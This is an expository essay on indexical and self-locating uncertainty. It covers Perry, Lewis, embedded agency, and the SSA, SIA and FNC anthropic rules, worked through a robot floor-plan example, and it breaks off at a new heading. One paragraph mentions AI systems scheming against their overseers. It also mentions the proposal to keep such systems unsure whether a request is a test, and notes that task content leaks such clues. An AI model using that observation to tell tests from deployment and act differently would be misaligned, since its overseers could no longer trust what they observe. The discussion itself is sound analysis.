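# Indexical uncertainty and abstraction: how an agent inside the world represents not knowing where it is

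## An agent inside the world it describes

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about one's own position in the world: where one is, what time it is, or who one is. The name comes from indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on the speaker, the place and the time. Philosophers usually introduce the subject with an example from Perry (1979). In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, he recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him it was leaking. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but Perry got no closer to finding him. Then he realized that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to fix it.

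Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief was "I am making a mess", and he argues that no other wording explains why he then looked into his own cart. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which still uses "I". A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" has the same problem, because he would have to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also be wrong about that. If he had shaved and forgotten, the description would not fit him, but "I am making a mess" would still be true. Pointing would not explain it either. Suppose there were mirrors at the ends of the counter, and Perry saw a messy shopper in one of them, pointed, and said "he is making a mess" without recognizing himself. He would have a true belief about the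 right man, but he would speed up to catch him instead of looking into his own cart.

The same gap exists for times and places. A professor who knows that his meeting starts at noon sits still at noon, and gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. A hiker is lost beside a lake that he described correctly in his own hiking guide. Perry called beliefs about where, when and who one is "locating beliefs". The spatial metaphor can mislead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out, because the shopper knew where he was and what time it was, but not which individual he was. A position here therefore includes the place and time a thinker might occupy and the individual the thinker might be. Some philosophers deny that beliefs about position are a distinct kind, though Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still held that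 there are essential indexicals in his original sense.

### Worlds with a marked position

A possible world is a way things might be, with every fact settled. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about which possible world is actual. In the standard probabilistic treatment, the thinker spreads credence, meaning degree of belief expressed as a probability, over the possible worlds so that the total is 1. An observation rules out the worlds that conflict with it, and the thinker scales up the credences in the remaining worlds so that they total 1 again. Perry's discovery does not fit this scheme well. In a version of the story where he already knows everything about the store and its customers except which customer he is, the discovery rules out no worlds.

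Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, took the remedy from W. V. Quine's example of a cat that is running from a dog and wants to be on a roof. A set of possible worlds can't adequately describe this wish, because a world might contain two very similar cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. We can't say whether the cat wants or fears that world until we mark one of the two cats. Quine therefore suggested pairing each world with a designated point in space and time. The cat wants the pair if the point marks the cat on the roof and fears it if the point marks the cat in the dog's jaws. Such a pair is called a centered world. The definition varies in ways that rarely matter. Lewis noted that one could mark an inhabitant instead of a point, in case two inhabitants ever share a point, and the Stanford entry uses a triple of world, time and individual.

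Perry preferred to keep the existing account of what people believe and distinguish the ways in which they believe it. Lewis thought this worked as well as his own proposal but was more complicated. Centered worlds have an advantage for calculation because one can assign probabilities to them directly. Lewis said that "very little" happens to decision theory after the switch, since the thinker has a probability distribution over centered worlds instead of worlds and the rest of the theory stays the same.

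The chain rule of probability then splits the joint distribution into two factors:

P(world, position) = P(world) × P(position | world)

The first factor represents the empirical uncertainty. The second is the credence the thinker would give each position after learning which world is actual. If some world has probability 1, the first factor equals 1 for that world, and any remaining uncertainty is indexical.

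Lewis was somewhat too optimistic about "very little". The usual rule for learning is conditionalization: on learning E, set the new credence in each possibility to the old credence given E. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this handles the shopper, whose credence in "I am the messy shopper" jumps to 1. But conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. At half past eleven the professor is certain that it is not yet noon, and half an hour later he has to give that up. The rule works as it is when no time passes, but it needs an amendment to handle the passage of time, and several have been proposed.

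### Too small to hold the world

Nothing so far requires the thinker to be a part of the world in question. Most formal theories of rational choice in fact leave the thinker outside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, draw the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, and he is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game that it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is in hers. She has no clear line between what comes in and what goes out, she is smaller than her surroundings, she can reason about herself and change herself, and she consists of the same sort of stuff as everything around her. An agent like Emmy, a part of the world it models and smaller than that world, is an embedded agent. (Surroundings large enough may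 also contain copies of her, which makes the question of her position a good deal harder.)

Of these features, the agent's smallness causes the most trouble for the standard scheme, as a counting argument shows. If the agent's memory has n bits, it can be in at most 2ⁿ states. A world that contains this memory and one further bit that varies independently of it has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states. At least two of those world states must therefore share a memory state, so the agent's model represents them identically. A reasoner in the standard scheme needs even more memory, because it has to hold every candidate world and not just the right one.

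*Embedded World-Models*, a companion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a second argument for the same conclusion. A complete model of the world has to include the agent, and the agent includes the model. The model would therefore have to include a fully detailed model of itself, as big as the whole agent, and there is no space for that inside the agent's head.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a formal setting in which an agent's capacity is limited because the agent is part of its world. One example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an unbounded grid of cells in which each cell turns black or white according to the state of its eight neighbors. The grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it can be an agent, with some cells serving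 as its inputs, some as its outputs and some as its memory. Earlier work on learning with limited capacity imposed the limit by hand, for example by capping what the agent may store. Here no cap is necessary, because the grid has more capacity than any finite patch of it. They also prove that when everything that can affect the agent's memory passes through its input cells, the agent only partly observes its environment.

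More computing power does not obviously get around this. AIXI, an idealized learner due to Marcus Hutter, has no limit on its computation and weighs every environment that a program could generate. But no program could generate AIXI itself. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, an environment that contains a second AIXI agent is therefore not among those the first one considers, and theorems that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply. According to MIRI, AIXI's predictions are still nearly as good, in a precise sense, as those of any computable predictor. The known guarantees about its actions, however, depend on the true environment being among those it considers.

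The counting argument assumes that the rest of the world can vary freely, but a world with enough symmetry might have a short description that leaves nothing out. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* allows for this exception but doubts that it covers most real systems, such as the streets of New York down to the last atom. An agent might also know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, which could be quite compact, but be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. It would then have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of things it already accepts, and its compact knowledge would not help it find out what is behind the next door.

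### Keeping less

The agent has to make do with abstractions. An abstraction is a summary that discards detail but still supports reliable predictions about chosen features. The textbook case is a gas in a box. A liter of air at room temperature contains more than 10²² molecules, and a full description would need three coordinates and three components of velocity for each of them. For most purposes nobody needs any of that. To a good approximation the pressure on the walls is

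p = NkT / V

where N is the number of molecules, V the volume, k a fixed constant, and T the temperature, which measures the molecules' average energy of motion. Three measured numbers stand in for more than 10²³. They are useless, on the other hand, for predicting where one particular molecule will be a second from now. Whether a summary is any good depends on the questions it has to answer.

The predictions need not be exact either. A chip designer treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as a logical zero, even though noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output. A street map leaves out potholes and water mains but still shows distances reliably.

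A folding map usually has no dot marking where the reader is standing. Lewis remarked that such a map is incomplete without being misleading, since it does not distort the countryside, but readers cannot learn from it where they are. An embedded agent's world-model, its internal description of what the world contains and how it behaves, can likewise be accurate without showing where the agent is. The agent then has to infer its location from what it observes.

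### A robot behind a blue door

In a toy example, a robot is in a building with one of two floor plans and gives each plan a credence of 1/2. The short plan has two rooms in a row, the first with a blue door and the second with a red one. The long plan has four rooms, with blue, blue, red and blue doors, in that order. Someone picked a room at random and put the robot in it, and there are no other robots in the building.

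The floor plans are abstractions. They leave out the furniture, the wiring and nearly everything about the robot, so each plan stands for an enormous class of possible worlds with the same rooms and doors. Treating each plan as one world does no harm in this example. That gives six centered worlds, one for each room of each plan. Under the short plan the robot is equally likely to be in either room, so each gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under the long plan each room gets 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

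Now the robot sees that its door is blue. This rules out the short plan's second room and the long plan's third. The four remaining possibilities had a total credence of 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 = 5/8, so dividing each one's credence by 5/8 brings the total back to 1.

| Plan | Room | Door | Credence before looking | Credence after seeing blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | blue | 1/4 | 0.4 |
| Short | 2 | red | 1/4 | 0 |
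| Long | 1 | blue | 1/8 | 0.2 |
| Long | 2 | blue | 1/8 | 0.2 |
| Long | 3 | red | 1/8 | 0 |
| Long | 4 | blue | 1/8 | 0.2 |

After seeing a blue door, the robot has raised its credence in the long plan from 0.5 to 0.6. A random room has a blue door with probability 3/4 under the long plan and 1/2 under the short one, so a blue door favors the long plan by 3 to 2. Counting both plans together, the robot's credence that it is in the first room in the row has risen from 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375 to 0.6, and its credence that it is in the second room has dropped from 0.375 to 0.2.

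Seeing one door therefore changes the robot's beliefs about the building and about its own position there in the same step. The door is evidence about the plan only because the plans differ in how many of their positions have a blue door. The calculation also depends on the robot's random placement, which determines the factor P(position | world). If there were copies of the robot in several rooms, there might be no random placement to determine this factor, and people disagree about what should replace it.

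If the robot had seen a red door, its credence would have been 2/3 in the short plan and 1/3 in the long one. Each plan has just one red door, so learning the plan would then have been enough to identify its room. After the robot sees a blue door, learning the plan identifies the room only if the plan is the short one. If it is the long one, three rooms remain possible, each with credence 1/3.

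## Telling uncertainty about position from uncertainty about the world

Even after learning that its building has the long plan, the robot behind the blue door does not know which room it is in. Two tests help to tell questions about its position from questions about the world. The map test is whether a complete map of the world would settle the question. The two-agent test is whether two agents in the same world could give different answers and both be right.

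Uncertainty about "How many rooms does the building have?" is empirical, because a complete map would settle it and two robots that gave different numbers could not both be right. Under the two-agent test, "Which room am I in?" is clearly a question about position, since robots in different rooms should give different answers. The map test is less straightforward. A floor plan would not settle the question, but a complete map would also show the robot. Since the robot knows it is the only one in the building, it could find the room on the map that contains a robot and conclude that it is in that room.

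If there were identical robots in all three blue rooms and the rooms looked the same from the inside, each robot could have a complete and correct map and still not know which of the three robots on it was itself. That uncertainty would be purely indexical. The single robot's uncertainty about its room is indexical relative to the floor plan, and a more detailed map would turn it into uncertainty about the world. An embedded agent never has a complete map, so it can have a good deal of this relative uncertainty even if nothing else in the world resembles the agent.

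### Two gods who know everything

Lewis used a story about two gods to argue that some ignorance survives complete knowledge of the world. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. A proposition here is the set of possible worlds in which some claim holds. Both gods know exactly which possible world is theirs, so they know every true proposition, but neither knows which of the two gods he is. Lewis concluded that a god who found out would learn something other than a proposition, since he already knew all the true ones.

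The argument only needs the gods' predicament to be possible, not likely. A god who knows everything could fail to notice which mountain he is on if, as Lewis suggested, the gods see every part of their world equally well, because the view would not reveal where either was looking from.

Lewis also answered an objection from haecceitists, who think that two worlds can be exactly alike in their qualities and differ only in which individual is which. On their view there is a second world in which the gods have traded places. The god on the tallest mountain is then missing a proposition, because he doesn't know which of these two worlds is his. Lewis replied that we can tell him which it is. He now knows that the gods have not traded places, but there are still two mountains in his world and he could be on either. He even knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest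 mountain", but he doesn't know that those words, coming from him, would express it. If he were the other god, the same words would express a different proposition, which he knows to be false.

### Two remedies

If the argument works, a theory of belief needs more than thinkers and propositions. Lewis and Perry added different things, and Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume, shows the difference. Heimson thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", as Hume once did, and his state of mind may match Hume's as closely as we like. Yet Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. They live in the same world, so if they believed the same proposition, they would both be right or both be wrong.

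Lewis took the objects of belief to be properties that people ascribe to themselves. Hume and Heimson both ascribe to themselves the property of having written the *Treatise*, which Hume has and Heimson lacks. Each such property corresponds to the set of centered worlds in which the marked individual has it. Beliefs about the world at large fit the same pattern. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. So Lewis thought that all belief is self-locating. Learning chemistry helps a thinker work out which possible world he is in, while reading a signpost helps him work out where he is in that world.

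Perry kept ordinary propositions as the objects of belief and added belief states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a belief state as an internal condition that gives the believer different propositions in different surroundings. Hume and Heimson are in the same belief state, but it gives Hume the true proposition that Hume wrote the *Treatise* and Heimson the false proposition that Heimson wrote it. Since the state explains what people do, Perry could say that the messy shopper already believed the right proposition about himself and later came to believe it through a new state.

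Suppose two robots run the same software and each stores 2 as its current room. One is in room 2 and the other is in room 4. Lewis would say that both ascribe to themselves the property of being in room 2. Perry would say that both are in the same belief state but believe different propositions. Lewis and Perry would agree that the robot in room 2 is right and that both robots will set off in the same direction.

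Lewis preferred his own version because he thought the objects assigned to beliefs should describe what is in the believer's head, and Perry's propositions also depend on the surroundings. But Perry's belief states can describe what is in the believer's head. In practice, most philosophers take what they need from either account. De Ponte, discussing Perry's 2019 book on the subject, notes that Lewis's account may be more widely used today, although hardly anyone accepts all of it, since it includes the doctrine that other possible worlds are as real as ours. One can assign probabilities to centered worlds without accepting that doctrine.

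### A photon and a digit of pi

A half-silvered mirror reflects a photon with probability 1/2 and otherwise lets it through. Computers calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi long ago, but someone who has not looked it up might reasonably give a probability of 1/2 to its being even. The probabilities are the same, but the two kinds of uncertainty may be different.

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the photon is reflected in one branch of reality and not in another. Someone who knows this and has not yet looked at the detector is unsure only about which branch they are in. Their uncertainty is indexical, and it passes the two-agent test because an observer in one branch will correctly report a reflection while an observer in the other correctly reports none. Uncertainty about whether the digit of pi is even is logical. The digit is the same in every branch,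 so if two people disagree about it, one of them has made a mistake, and they could find out who by calculating, without looking at the world.

The photon's classification depends on the physics. If only one outcome occurs, as other interpretations of quantum mechanics hold, then someone who hasn't looked is unsure which world is actual, and the uncertainty is empirical. The digit's classification is the same under every interpretation.

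Logical uncertainty also causes a problem that centered worlds do not solve. Lewis pointed out that 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 both hold in every possible world. If a thinker's beliefs are just probabilities spread over worlds, every truth of arithmetic, including these two, gets probability 1. A credence of 1/2 in "the digit is even" is therefore impossible. Marking a position in each world makes no difference, because the digit is the same at every position. Lewis suspected that this problem was independent of the one he was working on, and he set it aside. In practice, one can treat the digit as a random draw from all the digits about which one knows equally little. This gives a sensible probability, but it leaves open how to assign probabilities to claims when some combinations of them are contradictory.

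| Question | Would a complete map settle it? | Could two agents in one world differ and both be right? | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many rooms are there? | yes | no | empirical |
| Which room am I in? (one robot) | yes, if the robot knows that it is the only one | yes | indexical relative to the floor plan |
| Which room am I in? (three identical robots) | no | yes | purely indexical |
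| Is the trillionth digit of pi even? | only with calculation | no | logical |

### Irreducible in what sense?

Some writers on AI define indexical uncertainty as irreducible uncertainty that comes from expecting to be in more than one possible future world. In their example, an AI system will soon run as five instances, two of which will see a green greeting on the screen and three a red one. On this view, the AI can know all this in advance and still expect to see green with probability 40% and red with probability 60%, and more information about the future would not change these numbers.

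The objection to this definition is that it confuses future worlds with positions in one world. All five instances are in the same world, and the AI knows which world it is, but it doesn't know which of the five positions will be its own. That is a better description, although before the copying there is only one AI with five successors, and it isn't obvious that there is a further fact about which of them it will become. Once the five instances exist, and before any of them has looked at the screen, each can clearly wonder which it is.

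"Irreducible" needs a qualification as well. Facts about the world cannot reduce this uncertainty, but an instance only has to look at its screen to find out whether it is one of the two or one of the three. Likewise, a complete map does not tell the three identical robots apart, but a robot that leaves its room and walks along the row will soon find out where it started. (The 40% and 60% come from giving each instance equal weight. Whether that is the right rule is a separate question, and the one behind the puzzle of Sleeping Beauty.)

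### What time is it?

Lewis also gave a pure example for time. An insomniac lies awake on the night of 13–14 February 1978, wondering what time it is. He knows perfectly well what his world is like and that he lies awake wondering all night. Lewis said that the ignorance belongs to a momentary stage of the insomniac, such as the one at 3:49 a.m., which knows the man's whole history but does not know which stage of that history it is.

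People who ask what time it is are usually uncertain about more than their position in time. A traveler wakes in a hotel room and looks at a watch that shows twenty to ten. Whether the watch has stopped is an empirical question. If it is running, it may still be set to the time at home, and the traveler then has to add seven hours and work out whether the result falls on today's date or tomorrow's. Until the traveler does the sum, there is a little logical uncertainty. Only the remaining uncertainty is about the traveler's own position in time, and a reliable clock would remove all three kinds.

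The building example shows how uncertainty about position and uncertainty about the world can mix. In the original case, with one robot, an unknown plan and a blue door, suppose the robot wonders whether the next door along the row is red. It is red if the robot is in the short plan's first room, which has a credence of 0.4, or the long plan's second room, which has 0.2, so the robot's credence that it is red is 0.6. This rises to 1 if the robot learns that the plan is short and falls to 1/3 if it learns that the plan is long. If it learns the room number instead, its credence becomes 2/3 for the first room, 1 for the second, and 0 for the fourth, which has no next door. If the robot is in the first room of the long plan, it needs to know both the plan and the room number to be sure of the answer.

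Writers on AI similarly distinguish a system's world-model from its knowledge of its own situation. A system might know a lot about computers and laboratories but not know whether the request it is handling is a test. Some of these writers think developers could keep capable systems unsure of their situation, so that the systems could do useful work but would find it hard to scheme against their overseers. However, the tasks themselves reveal a lot about that situation. A request for help with a publicity campaign, for example, contains many clues about where and when someone will use the answer.

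### Would a good description do?

Skeptics can reasonably object that the gods and the three identical robots are very unusual thinkers, since nearly every real thinker has some description that fits it and nothing else. In another of Perry's examples, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself without recognizing the subject. If he thinks of himself as the one bearded man in a plaid shirt who is reading that biography, he only needs to learn where that man is, which is an ordinary fact. The Stanford entry points out that ordinary facts stop helping him only if there is a second bearded reader somewhere, or if he at least suspects that there is one. This is why the literature contains mirror-image universes and pairs of amnesiacs with identical experiences, and one may doubt whether a theory of belief should rest on intuitions about them.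 The single robot in the building supports the skeptics, since it can think of itself as the only robot in the building and find itself on a good map.

Lewis replied that books help Lingens only because he also believes that he himself is in a certain perceptual situation, with this page in front of him. That is already a belief about his position, and he combines it with what he reads. The robot likewise has to take itself to be the robot on the map. I think most readers will find this reply correct but limited, and the Stanford entry concedes that it weakens the original argument.

 

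A better reply starts with a case in which a bear attacks John while David looks on. They agree about all the relevant facts, including that the bear is attacking John, yet John curls up in a ball and David runs for help. The case is ordinary, and neither of them is ignorant of anything. John seems to have a belief that David lacks, namely "the bear is attacking me".

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, the best-known skeptics, deny that such cases call for a special kind of belief. Suppose Mike's trousers are on fire. Mike and his friend Andy both believe this, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. According to Cappelen and Dever, Mike drops and Andy doesn't because only Mike can directly make Mike drop, so the two men can have the same beliefs and desires and still act differently. Cappelen and Dever also think that Perry's supermarket story is an instance of a much older puzzle.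 In their version, a shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. The shopper changes course when he realizes that Superman is Clark Kent. As in Perry's story, a discovery about identity changes what the shopper does, but this discovery doesn't involve the word "I".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that one theory might cover both stories while "I" remains a distinctive way of thinking about someone, different from any name or description. It also reports doubts about whether differences in ability can fully explain every case.

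Ofra Magidor gave the skeptics a more everyday example. Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she reaches into her pocket for a banknote. She needs no intention about herself, because she picks the means without deliberating, much as she moves her shoulder blade without thinking about it. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, accepts that this is action without an "I" thought, but argues that there could be no such example for "now". Ofra is the one who donates because the intention was hers, and one person's intention cannot be expressed in another person's action. But having an intention does not explain when someone acts, because people can keep an intention for hours before acting on it. If someone does a physiotherapy exercise at 12:03, his having the intention at 12:03 does not explain why he acted then. Even an intention to exercise "at 12:03" does not explain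 it unless he also realized that it was 12:03 now.

Morgan adds that both sides had argued almost entirely about "I", assuming that "I" and "now" either both have a special connection with action or both lack one. If he is right, Cappelen and Dever's examples do not support their general claim that indexical thought has no such connection. They may still be right about "I", at least for simple actions such as Ofra's.

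### Building a robot that can find itself

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) ask what a general-purpose robot would need in order to plan and act in surroundings its designers could not predict. A chess program only has to tell the present position on the board from later ones, and a present tense is enough for that. A robot that reasons about dates and durations needs a way to think of the current time. A fixed description would not work, because the description that picks out the current time changes from one instant to the next.

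A robot needs a way to represent "here" once it can see. A robot with a moving camera sees things at certain distances and directions from the camera. It has to place them relative to the camera's position before it knows about any objects, so it cannot use objects to define that position. The designers could build in a description of the robot's body and have the robot locate everything relative to whatever fits the description. Ismael and Pollock call such a robot brittle, because if it ever discovered that nothing fit the description, it would have to give up everything it had learned through its senses.

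They give two reasons for adding an "I". First, a robot may have goals for itself. Designers could write these goals in terms of "the first type 17 robot constructed", but only if they could be sure the description would pick out the right machine wherever it went. Second, even a robot with no such goals has to learn what it can do in order to make plans, and for that it must distinguish its own actions from things that merely happen.

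This does not require the robot to have a definite location. Ismael and Pollock describe a machine with cameras in the corners of a room, its electronics in a box on the ceiling, and hands on small carts that drive around the floor. It can find out which hands are its own by comparing the movements it senses in them with the movements it sees. It never has to decide whether it is on the ceiling or on the floor. (They go on to argue, much more controversially, that "I" need not refer to anything at all, so that the robot might believe "I exist" and be wrong.)

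Their argument is compatible with Morgan's if planning requires more than acting does. Ofra can reach into her pocket without thinking about herself because she doesn't need to work out who should do it or how. But a robot that wants a door closed, and has to work out whether it or another robot can reach the door, must tell its own abilities from the other robot's. Even then, the robot doesn't need the word "I". Ruth Millikan imagined creatures who each have a private name that they use only in thoughts about their own situation, and a robot could use a serial number in the same way. For the number to work as "I" does, the robot must connect it with its own sensors and motors without first having to find out whose number it is.

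## Assigning probabilities to positions

Suppose the builder now puts a copy of the robot in every room, so there are two robots under the short plan and four under the long one. The copies run the same software, and each knows the whole setup and starts with a credence of 1/2 in each plan. One copy sees that its door is blue. How confident should it be that the building has the long plan?

With only one robot, the answer was 0.6, and nobody disputes it because someone had picked the robot's room at random. With copies, nobody picks a room, and every room has a robot in it whichever plan the builder used. Under both plans, some robot was certain to see a blue door.

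A different random pick would give a different answer that is just as safe. Suppose four robots with different serial numbers are waiting in a warehouse, and the builder fills the rooms with robots drawn at random. Under the short plan, two of them stay in the warehouse. A given robot has a 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4 probability of ending up behind a blue door under the short plan, and a 3/4 probability under the long one. If it finds itself behind a blue door, it should give the long plan a credence of 0.75.

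A copy has no history of this kind. It could reason as if someone had put it in a random room, reason as if it might have stayed in the warehouse, or make neither assumption. All three policies have defenders, and they lead to different answers.

### Three rules and one blue door

Let P(w) be the robot's credence in a world w before it accounts for its own existence and what it sees. Let N(w) be the number of robots in w, and n(w) the number of those that have the same evidence as this robot. Each rule below gives every world a weight, and the robot then scales the weights to total 1.

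Compartmentalized conditioning only discards the worlds in which nobody has the robot's evidence:

weight of w = P(w) if n(w) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

The robot then divides each world's credence among the positions in it that fit the evidence. Both plans have a blue door, so seeing one rules out neither plan, and the long plan stays at 0.5. Seeing a red door would also have left it at 0.5, since both plans have one. The argument for this rule is that the robot already knew somebody would see blue and somebody would see red, so it has learned only about its own position, not about the building.

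The self-sampling assumption, or SSA, tells the robot to reason as a random member of the robots that exist. As *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) puts it, an observer keeps the ordinary probabilities for worlds and treats its own position in each world as a random selection from the observers there. The weight is therefore

weight of w = P(w) × n(w) / N(w)

Half of the short plan's robots see a blue door, as do three quarters of the long plan's. The weights are 1/4 and 3/8, so the long plan gets a probability of 0.6, as it did when the random placement was real.

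The self-indication assumption, or SIA, adds that one's own existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. Applied together with SSA, it multiplies each weight by N(w), which cancels the division:

weight of w = P(w) × n(w)

One robot sees blue under the short plan and three do under the long plan, so a robot that sees blue assigns the long plan a probability of 0.75. It already assigned the long plan 2/3 before looking at any door, because that plan has twice as many robots.

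| Rule | Relative weights, short : long | Credence in the long plan | Credence in being in the first room of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditioning | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| SSA | 2 : 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| SSA with SIA | 1 : 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that the robot splits the long plan's credence equally among its three blue rooms. Someone who only wanted to know where the robot was, and didn't care about floor plans, would still have to choose a rule.

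The best argument for SSA comes from very large universes. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, takes it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the universe is large enough, someone makes each possible mistaken measurement. The fact that someone obtained a certain reading is then no evidence, because someone would have obtained it anyway. An astronomer can still learn from a telescope if she treats the reading as her own and assumes that most observers' readings are right. Very large universes are a serious problem for compartmentalized conditioning, which would never discard anything in one, so the astronomer would learn nothing.

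### Conditioning on every memory

Neal thinks that SSA and SIA are both ad hoc. He proposes to use all the evidence one has, down to the name of one's kindergarten teacher, but to leave out the indexical part, that these memories are one's own. What remains is the fact that someone in the world has exactly these memories. He calls the method full non-indexical conditioning, or FNC:

weight of w = P(w) × P(someone has exactly these memories | w)

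Suppose the copies' memories vary at random, for example because each has picked up its own sensor noise, and each robot behind a blue door has a tiny probability ε of having exactly the same memories as the reasoning robot. Under the short plan, only one robot could match, with probability ε. Under the long plan, three could, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)³, which is very nearly 3ε. The credence in the long plan is therefore about 3ε / (ε + 3ε) = 0.75. This is the same result as with SIA, but it doesn't require assuming that one's existence is evidence for worlds with more observers.

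If the copies are exact duplicates, ε is 1. Someone is then certain to have these memories under either plan, so the answer drops to 0.5.

Between these cases, the answer depends on how much irrelevant detail the robots remember. If each copy tosses a coin once and stores the result, ε is 1/2 and the long plan gets probability 0.64. With three tosses it gets 0.73, and with ten it gets 0.75 to two decimal places. This is odd, because the tosses have nothing to do with the floor plan. Neal replies that exact duplicates are unrealistic. In any realistic case, details differ between rooms, such as whether a fly crawls up or down the wall, so the probability is always close to 0.75.

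For the plans, FNC and compartmentalized conditioning are the same calculation. Both keep the worlds where somebody has the evidence, and they give different results only if one of them uses a coarser description of that evidence. A robot that used compartmentalized conditioning and included its sensor noise would also arrive at 0.75. FNC therefore has the same trouble as compartmentalized conditioning with very large universes, where someone is bound to have any given set of memories. Neal restricts FNC to universes small enough that they are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories.

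### Three identical rooms

Once the robot has a credence for the long plan, it has to divide it among the three blue rooms. Adam Elga's indifference principle, from 2004, covers exactly this. If two positions in the same world are subjectively indistinguishable, they should have the same credence:

P(position a | w) = P(position b | w)

Exact duplicates in the long plan's blue rooms would each assign probability 1/3 to each room. The principle compares only positions within one world, so it doesn't determine the credence in the plan itself and is compatible with any of the rules above.

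The argument for the principle of indifference is symmetry, since the robot has no evidence that favors one room over another. The principle doesn't require that the robot's room was chosen at random. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) make a comparison with the Monty Hall game in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. A contestant can reasonably give each of the three doors a probability of 1/3 without believing that the host chose the door at random.

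One objection to the indifference principle is that it helps to make people believe they are brains in vats. Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, imagines a world in which somebody keeps making brains in vats, each in a state exactly like yours. Suppose your credence in that world is one in a million. If each new brain gets that same weight, then after a billion brains the odds are about a thousand to one that you live there, and indifference makes it almost certain that you are one of the brains. But this result comes mostly from letting the world gain weight as brains are added, as Elga's treatment of updating and SIA both do. Under compartmentalized conditioning, your credence in the world stays at one in a million. You would think you were a brain only if you already believed you lived in that world, which is much easier to accept.

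Cosmologists face a version of this problem because some models of the universe contain enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance with false memories. If they far outnumber ordinary observers, indifference suggests that you are probably one. Your memories of learning physics would then probably be false, including those of the physics that led you to this conclusion. *Realism about the external world* (2026) rejects the assumption that you are one kind of observer or the other and don't know which. On its account, you are simply your present "self state", and the useful question is what that state will learn next. If so, indifference has nothing to apply to. But the identical robots would still need probabilities for what they will see when they leave their rooms, and it isn't clear that these are any easier to find.

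One can also deny that symmetry determines how to divide a world's credence among its positions. Meacham's version of compartmentalized conditioning divides it in proportion to the prior credences in those positions, and the axioms of probability do not require these priors to be equal. An agent might, for example, assign higher priors to positions with shorter descriptions.

Strict duplicates are rare. Meacham gives the example of wondering whether it is 7:00 or 7:05. The two possibilities belong to different worlds, because different amounts of time have passed since he last looked at the clock. Similarly, if robots have different sensor noise, each complete world has at most one robot that fits the evidence. The symmetry then has to come from an earlier step, which assigns equal credence to the worlds where this particular noise occurred in room 1, room 2 or room 4.

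### Whom to count

SSA needs a reference class, the set of observers from which one is supposed to be a random member. In the building, it seemed natural to count the robots in the rooms. If the robot instead counts only robots that see blue doors, every member of the class sees one under both plans, so the robot learns nothing from seeing its own and the probability of the long plan stays at 0.5. If it counts all the robots in the rooms plus a hundred in another town, who exist under either plan, the fractions that see a blue door become 1/102 and 3/104, and the probability of the long plan rises to 0.746. Changing the reference class can therefore move SSA from the answer of compartmentalized conditioning to nearly that of SIA. SIA doesn't have this problem, because N(w) cancels out.

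The best-known consequence of SSA is the Doomsday argument, due to Brandon Carter and John Leslie. Suppose you assign a credence of 1/2 to humanity dying out soon, after 10¹¹ people have lived, and 1/2 to it colonizing the galaxy and eventually reaching a total of 10¹⁴. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you are a random member of all humans who ever live, the probability of having this birth rank is 1/10¹¹ in the first case and 1/10¹⁴ in the second. Taking your birth rank into account therefore lowers your credence in colonization from 1/2 to about 0.001, even without new evidence about threats such as asteroids or wars.

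Leslie accepted this. Neal considers it absurd, mostly because it depends on the choice of reference class. If archaeologists found that another 10¹¹ people had once lived in China, the odds of colonization would double. If our descendants put computers in their brains and no longer counted as human, the argument might not apply to colonization at all. If we counted intellectual communities instead of people, the argument would favor colonization, because there were many communities in the past, there is one now, and a civilization that spread through the galaxy would probably stay in touch and so remain one community. Bostrom had compared the choice of a reference class to the choice of a prior, which also differs from person to person. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas deciding who counts as human expresses, if anything, an ethical judgment, and it is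 hard to see why that should affect a forecast.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the Doomsday effect completely. The larger future has a thousand times as many people, so SIA multiplies its odds by a thousand. This cancels the factor of a thousand by which the Doomsday argument favors the smaller future.

### The presumptuous philosopher

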